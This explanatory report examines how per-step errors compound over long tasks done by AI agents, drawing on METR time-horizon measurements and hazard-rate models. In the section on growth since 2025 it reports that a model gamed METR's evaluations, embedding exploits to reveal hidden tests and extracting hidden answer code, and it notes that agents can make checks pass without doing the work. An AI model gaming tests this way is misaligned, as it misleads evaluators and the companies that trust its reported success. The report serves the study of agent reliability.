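# How errors at each step limit the use of autonomous AI agents by companies and criminals

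## Agents, steps and how error rates multiply

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. The tools might be a web browser, a company database or a computer's command line. Companies use agents for work such as writing software and handling customers' requests, and criminals have tried them too. In either case the agent has to get many actions right in a row, often with nobody watching. A long chain of actions can fail most of the time even when each action is nearly certain to succeed. This follows from simple arithmetic, but it is harder to tell whether the arithmetic describes real agents, and the answer affects which jobs people can sensibly give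 them.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent opens the email, reads the supplier, invoice number and amount, finds the matching purchase order, checks that the goods arrived, chooses the account to charge, enters the invoice in the ledger and schedules the payment. Each of these is a step, meaning one action or decision in the agent's run, such as a command, a tool call or an edit. A single invoice could easily take twenty steps if every lookup and form is counted separately. To do any of this, the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a working loop. The scaffold passes the model's chosen action to the accounting system, returns the result and prompts the model for its next action.

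Some scaffolds add planning aids or automatic retries, so a comparison between models can end up measuring differences between their scaffolds. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, avoided this by running 19 models in the same plain loop, with no custom planner, summariser or retry logic, on long jobs that consist of requests to business software. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) formally describes such a run as a sequence of actions and observations that ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit, after which a program scores the state of the files or databases left behind. It treats the number of tool calls a correct solution needs separately from the time a person would take over the same task, because the two can differ a good deal. For example, a clerk may take five minutes to process each of two invoices, while an agent needs eight steps for one and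 forty for the other.

The per-step success rate, p, is the probability that the agent does a single step correctly. The task success rate is the probability that the whole task ends correctly, with the right supplier getting the right amount only once. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as correct if the agent updates its state correctly from the previous one, even if the previous one was already wrong. By this count, an agent that misreads £1,400 as £4,100 and then enters £4,100 in the ledger has made one error, not two, although the payment is still wrong.

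### The formula and its two readings

Assume that a task has n steps, that every one of them is necessary, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, and that nobody repairs an error once the agent has made it. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p. Each further step multiplies the result by p again, so for the whole task

task success rate = p^n

If p is 95% and each invoice takes twenty steps, the invoice agent gets roughly one invoice in three right, because 0.95^20 is about 0.36. The success rate is almost the same with p at 99% and a hundred steps, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

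The formula also runs backwards. Someone who needs a task success rate of at least s can ask how long a chain the agent can manage. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln s, and therefore

n = ln s / ln p

Both logarithms are negative, so their ratio is positive. Sinha and colleagues derive the same expression and call n the horizon length. The table lists chain lengths for several values of p, rounded to the nearest step.

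| Per-step success rate (p) | Task success, 20 steps | Task success, 100 steps | Longest chain at 50% success | Longest chain at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 | under 1 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of about 69 in every row, because p cancels out and leaves ln 0.5 / ln 0.99. An agent that errs once in a thousand steps can take 693 steps before its chance of finishing without an error falls to 50%. If the accounts department accepts only one bad invoice in a hundred, the same agent can take only ten steps per invoice. So a claim about how long a task an agent can do means little without the success rate that goes with it. This also applies to "time horizons", discussed later, which measure task length in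 human working time.

As the table shows, error rates that would look excellent in a single answer ruin a long task. But Sinha and colleagues argue that the same formula also lets small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks feasible. When errors are rare, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles it. A rise in p from 98% to 99% could pass for noise on a benchmark, yet it increases that number from 34 steps to 69. Sinha and colleagues also consider how p must rise for the number of steps to keep doubling at regular intervals. Starting from a single step, p has to go from 50% to 71%, then 84%, 92% and 96%, with each gain smaller than the one before. Progress on short tests could therefore seem to stall while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

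The formula doesn't show how hard those last gains are to get. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that per-step reliability rises with model size among open models, but only loosely (a correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of the parameter count) and with diminishing returns. No model in the study reached perfect reliability on any non-trivial task. The paper concludes that every model must fall below any fixed target if the task is long enough. That is true under the formula, and it is compatible with what Sinha and colleagues say, because "long enough" might mean 14 steps or 7,000.

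### From missile parts to language models

Engineers knew this formula long before AI agents existed. According to Høyland and Rausand's *A brief history of reliability* (1994), the first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War all failed, exploding on the launch pad or falling into the English Channel, although their builders had taken care over the quality of every part. Robert Lusser, who analysed the missile, derived what engineers now call Lusser's law. If a system works only when all its components work, and the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs. Two parts with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, which is lower than that of the weaker part alone. The expression p^n is the special case in which all n parts have the same reliability, p.

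In the mid-1950s, while in charge of reliability at the American army's rocket centre in Alabama, Lusser applied the rule to space travel. He told the reporter Reid Collins that "man can never go to the moon", because too much could go wrong. Collins retold the interview in *Lusser's Law*, published in The American Spectator. Lusser died in January 1969, and the first moon landing came that July. He was wrong about the moon, but he correctly predicted the crashes of West Germany's Starfighter jets. The product rule applies to a series of parts that must all work. It doesn't account for backup components or a crew able to fix a fault in flight, and a forecast that ignores these will be too pessimistic.

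The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the formula famous in AI, applying it to text rather than actions. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on those before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e stand for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, the same as p^n with p = 1 − e. LeCun judged the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, which is less than a paragraph. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700.

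In a podcast interview the same month, LeCun called the independence of errors, which the argument depends on, "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman objected that a model might be pulled back towards the truth, since the truth is well represented in its training data. LeCun disagreed, answering that developers can train a model on the questions people commonly ask, but those make up a tiny part of all possible questions, and outside them the model can go badly wrong. His slides for a 2025 seminar, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, state the independence assumption next to the formula.

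One reply is that some tokens carry more risk of error than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) note that models write coherent text over many pages and correct themselves along the way, which would be almost impossible with a uniform error rate of 1%. They explain this by proposing two error rates, one for "key" tokens that depend on distant context, such as those in a factual claim or at a change of topic, and a much lower one for all other tokens. Earlier measurements put key tokens at about 9% of ordinary text. Over 1,000 tokens, a uniform 1% error rate leaves a 0.004% chance of a text without errors. If only 90 of those tokens carry the 1% risk and the rest carry none, the chance is 40%.

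That alone only slows the decay, because 9% of a longer text is still more tokens. The decay stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark. Their reply is also somewhat weaker for agents. Much of what an agent does between actions is filler in their sense, but the actions themselves (which account to charge, whether to release the payment) look a lot like key tokens. Counting steps instead of tokens already excludes most of the filler.

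*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) offers another answer to LeCun. It treats such "snowballing" errors as a weakness in how a model carries out a plan while writing, and points out that software around the model could check for errors, go back and try something else. This is an ordinary remedy for an agent, whose scaffold is already software around a model. LeCun has lately emphasized a different problem. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which makes them a bad and possibly dangerous way to act. That claim is about what the models lack, and its truth doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

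By then other writers had applied the arithmetic to agents and to business. *The agentic surge a castle built on sand* (2026), an essay that follows LeCun, contrasts a small error in conversation, which amounts to a typo, with one in an agent's work, which could delete a database. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, an article for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Reeve and Behrens calculate that a model that is right 80% of the time per step has a 33% chance of completing five steps correctly. They write that for most business processes, anything below 99% reliability means checking every output, which cancels the gain in efficiency.

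The multiplication is correct, but the 99% threshold comes without a derivation. If it refers to the finished task, a five-step workflow would need a 99.8% success rate at each step. If it refers to single steps, the same workflow would succeed only 95% of the time. If the formula's assumptions hold, a company can use it to estimate how often to expect failure, but not to decide how much failure to accept. That must depend on what a check costs and what a mistake costs, which differ widely between a draft email and a bank transfer.

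### Three assumptions to test

As Miranda says, the algebra behind p^n is fine, but "the assumptions are the experiment". The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that p stays constant through the task, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Violations of these assumptions can push the estimate in opposite directions, so nobody can say in advance whether p^n underestimates or overestimates an agent's chance of success.

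The assumption that steps are independent is the easiest to doubt. Suppose 5% of invoices arrive as unreadable scans, and the agent gets every step wrong on those and every step right on the rest. Its per-step success rate is 95%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 36% of invoices over twenty steps. It actually completes 95%, because all the errors fall on the same few invoices. Real cases are less extreme, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same tendency in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. Successes at successive steps were positively correlated in both models tested, and multiplying the step rates understated the agents' reliability at every length beyond a few steps.

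Wan and colleagues found a much bigger gap. Their models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of chains of twenty, excluding chains that no model could pass. Pass rates on the long chains were 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtask rates. This is strong evidence against using p^n naively, but weaker evidence against independence than it seems. The agents received one overall goal and had to redo earlier subtasks only where the final grade depended on them. The typical successful run on a twenty-subtask chain took 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. Four independent steps at 93% would give a pass rate of about 75%, so the result might be due as much to how few subtasks were necessary as to how errors cluster. The formula is also hard to apply to real workflows, because n is seldom obvious there either.

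The assumption that p is constant also looks doubtful, and it may lead the formula to overestimate the agent's reliability. In the long runs that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* examined, average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and Sinha and colleagues also saw accuracy decline as a task went on. Part of this decline may come from runs that had already gone wrong, since an agent working from a false picture tends to get later steps wrong as well. Averages over whole runs cannot separate this failure to recover from a growing tendency to make new errors.

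The assumption that an agent never recovers from an error probably matters most. Some recent theory still relies on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, measures the distance between a model's output and the correct one in a way that never lets later tokens undo an earlier error. That is a reasonable simplification for comparing a finished text with a reference answer, but an agent sees the result of each action and may be able to correct a mistake. Miranda therefore proposes fitting a rival model to success rates at different task lengths. In this model, a system moves between being on track and off track, with some chance of recovering at every step. If it fits better, p^n describes the system poorly, even though the algebra is sound. For the invoice agent, much could depend on whether the accounting software rejects an amount that does not match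 the purchase order, and whether the agent reads the rejection.

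## How long a task agents can finish

The formula p^n requires a count of steps, but real tasks seldom have a clear number of them. The best-known measure of what agents can do uses human working time instead. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR thought length was worth measuring because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step, according to its post of the same title (2025). Compounding errors would produce that pattern, but so would a tendency for longer tasks to contain harder steps, and the time horizon alone can't be used to tell which is responsible.

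### From timed experts to a success curve

METR's collection had 228 tasks for most of 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

METR measures how long a task is by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate.

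METR then puts the model in a scaffold and launches six independent runs at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a bug in the scoring, and correct the results. This leaves a list of passes and fails, each with a human time beside it. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to the list:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is 1/2), and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

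The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR added in February 2026, METR's note on its modelling choices gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the model would fail about one in five tasks of that length. These two values give a β of roughly 0.6, and the resulting curve gives a success rate of about 95% on a five-minute task and 40% on a 24-hour one.

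*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists several of METR's figures for earlier models. The table combines them with the Opus 4.6 estimates and METR's 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.

| Model | Version of the tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
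| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

If an agent's chance of failing were the same in every minute of every task, its 50% horizon would be about 3 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8), so p^n with evenly spread steps doesn't fit these numbers well. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job. The people METR times are new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, whereas an experienced employee already knows the project and may need much less time. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, which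 involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

METR doesn't count repetition towards a task's length, so it treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, processing 1,000 invoices overnight is a task of a few minutes, although the firm may care a lot whether all 1,000 are correct.

### Growth since March 2025

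When METR published its first results in March 2025, the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the newest, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger collection of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly where a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. As estimates for newer models rose and those for older ones fell, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The models themselves hadn't changed, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the measured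 pace of progress depends on which tasks METR includes.

The new version also had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the uncertainty about the best models, but it remained large. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

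By May 2026 the tasks in the collection were becoming too short to measure the best models. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is little data for the upper end of the curve. An estimate above 16 hours is best read as "at least 16 hours, and possibly much more".

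A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. A company might face a similar problem if an agent makes the checks pass without doing the work, because the company's records will show a success and somebody will discover the failure later.

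There were also signs that the true horizon was longer than METR could measure. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the measured horizons suggested. These projects were very well specified, and an agent could test its work against a known standard as it went. The essay also predicts that METR's evaluators might struggle to build new software tasks long enough for the models of late 2026.

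*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, uses longer, more open-ended tasks. According to The Information's account of the post, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure has no stated success rate. It is presumably the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time, and the length at which they succeed 80% of the time is likely to be much shorter.

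A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the seven months originally found. It is in line with the more recent *Time Horizon 1.1*, which gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so it doesn't suggest a further acceleration. At this pace, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 48 hours in a little over seven months.

Models did less well on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see progress on designing evaluations, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models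 of a year earlier "clearly below" it. Apparently a design can meet that bar without being useful to METR's staff. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on work of this kind will remain hard to establish. Success rates are hard to measure when experts disagree about what counts as success, and fitting a curve to several hundred such tasks is harder still.

### How firm the numbers are

METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices identifies task selection as the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and the resulting estimates are often off by a factor of two in either direction. In the extreme case of Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, cuts the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine learning research problems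 on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR considers the high scores legitimate and suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

Errors in the human times also affect these measurements. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors tend to inflate the longest task lengths, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

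*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines a flaw that works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, though those who failed would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Including the general uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

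The doubling time is much more robust and changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This makes sense because if every task is really twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that grows with task difficulty would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

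The curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It uses item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. The paper allows any rising relationship between a task's difficulty and the time humans take to do it, rather than only a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of that time.

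The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. The largest corrections were to models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now well behind the frontier.

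They also found that repeated runs agree far more often than METR's method implies. If the fitted success rates were right and runs were independent, a model's runs at a given task would all pass or all fail about 60% of the time. They did so 83% of the time. A 50% success rate is therefore better understood as a mix of tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails than as an even chance on each task, and running a failed task again may help less than the figure suggests.

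Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They plotted an estimate of each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better measure of how fast ability has grown than of how many hours of work an agent can take on. They add that the roughly straight line seen for tasks of up to 30 hours needn't continue for longer ones. METR's November estimate of about a week is above 30 hours, so it is less certain than the earlier, shorter estimates.

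The shape of the curve affects the 80% horizon even more than the 50% one. METR fits a curve that approaches 100% success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even trivial ones. Those few failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The ratio between the two fell from 10 to between 4 and 5, about the same as for the 2025 models. So the table above is poor evidence that newer agents have become less dependable relative to the length of task they can finish. METR's published 80% horizons are probably somewhat too low for tasks like the ones it tests.

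### Benchmark horizons and real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well agents do work inside the two companies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

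The two announcements are compatible because an agent can complete some several-day tasks and still fail most three-hour tasks. The 46% figure implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's internal tasks, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's 80% horizons with those OpenAI and Google measured internally. Few of the latest models had a METR measurement, so Naam estimated their METR scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which Naam took from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about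 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

The larger ratios may be too high. METR's figures put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks, well over twice as fast as METR's trend. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to about 4 hours, or 7 if the correct February figure was 2 hours. That is 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a range that includes Naam's model-matched ratio of 33. The gap is probably real, but a factor of 30 is easier to defend than one of 133.

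Part of the gap arises because the two horizons are based on different people's working times. METR times outsiders who have never seen the task before, while OpenAI's two to four hours is presumably how long a researcher who knows the code and the project would take. If an outsider would need three times as long, a three-hour task at OpenAI would count as nine hours on METR's scale, and a twentyfold gap would shrink to about sevenfold.

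Like an outsider, an agent has to find out what the researcher already knows, and instructions that seem complete to a colleague may leave out most of what the agent needs to know. METR's tasks avoid this difficulty because they are designed to be self-contained. A company considering agents would face it, though better documentation might reduce it without any change to the model.

Tests also differ in what counts as success. A program scores METR's original tasks, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate test by the research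 group Epoch AI, in which no model met the group's standard for its own employees.

Selection probably affects the internal figures as well, because staff choose which tasks to delegate. If they give a better model harder work, the measured success rate could stay flat while the agent improves. This may explain some of the slow growth that Naam reports. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, which is one reason to keep using benchmarks to measure trends even if their absolute figures are misleading.

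Naam's article ends by answering three objections. One is that the Epoch index may not be the right basis for the comparison, and the arithmetic above supports that at least for the largest ratios. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little data from inside Anthropic to test this, and figures from the other two companies can't settle it. Naam criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a recent study of its research.

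The remaining objection is that some tasks are impossible. An employee may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies elsewhere, or for an experiment that the available data can't support. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it needs to complete all the others. Impossible tasks therefore strongly affect an 80% horizon measured on real work, but they affect a 50% horizon less. Since OpenAI's 50% horizon is also far below METR's, impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

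Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that agents are automating some components of AI research and development, but that people remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. This wider assessment is consistent with the modest internal time horizons.

The type of task may matter as much as its length when a company decides what to give an agent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A manager who knew only the overall figure of 46% would underestimate the agents on the checks and overestimate them on the coding tasks.

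## How failure risk varies within a task and between tasks

A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but it does not show when in a task the agent fails or which tasks it fails. An agent that fails half of its two-hour tasks might make errors at a steady rate throughout, make most of them in the first few minutes, or fail the same tasks every time. Its success rate on short jobs, and on jobs that a company repeats every day, depends heavily on which of these patterns holds.

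### A constant risk of failure

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simplest possible assumption to METR's first results. Each agent has one hazard rate, λ, which stays the same for every minute that the task would take a person. The agent then completes a task of length t with probability

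S(t) = exp(−λt)

This is p^n again, with the steps spread evenly over the time a human would take to do the task. The same formula describes radioactive decay, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, ln 2 / λ. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of it, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5). Ord used these ratios to estimate the wait for dependable agents. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had found by then, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait would be about 22 months.

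Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The exponential model predicts 0.32, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. If the model was right, tasks probably consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed, and agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

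People didn't follow the same curve. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then mean about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their errors, or that the average might combine people of different ability.

### A risk that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, for how the hazard rate changes:

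S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard rate rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With k at 0.6, it falls by about a quarter whenever the time worked so far doubles.

Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model. This convinced Ord to give up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published that February. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. As models improved, k changed little. Progress came almost entirely from changes in λ, which lowered the hazard rate by the same proportion at every point in a task.

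For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a lower k succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on short ones. The table shows this for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considers it can measure reliably with its 2026 tasks.

| k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 6% |
| 0.9 | 4 h 32 min | 9 min | 9% |
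| 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 50 s | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 45 min | under 1 s | 31% |

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 960 minutes, or two working days. With a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is 960 minutes divided by 69, or about 14 minutes. With k at 0.6, the divisor rises to 69^(1/0.6), or about 1,160, and the 99% horizon shrinks to 50 seconds. The agent might then reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range of k for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9, and the 99% horizon is about ten times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6.

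The far end of these curves should not be taken literally. The figure for people implies that someone who succeeds at 16-hour tasks half of the time fails more than 1% of one-second tasks, and the data used to fit the curve can't support that claim.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR's data don't favour the Weibull curve over the logistic one that METR uses. The logistic curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, although Ord finds the Weibull curve more plausible before considering the data. METR (2026) compared several types of curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. The Weibull curve did about as well as most versions of the logistic one, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

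The Weibull and logistic curves differ mainly for very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work needs 99% reliability.

The logistic curve alone doesn't give a stable estimate either. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. The alternative fit mentioned earlier, which counts every task under 15 minutes as a pass, implies almost 4 minutes. A few failures on easy tasks therefore change the estimate about tenfold.

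METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than its entire collection. An agent with a 99% success rate fails about 3 tasks in 300, and one with a 98% success rate fails about 6, so even 300 tasks would barely distinguish the two. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

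METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. That seems reasonable, but a growth rate is of limited use to a company that doesn't know whether the 99% horizon is now 20 seconds or 10 minutes.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Ord mentioned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that k can be below 1 even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance.

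| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 25% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 43.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33.4% | 5.5% |

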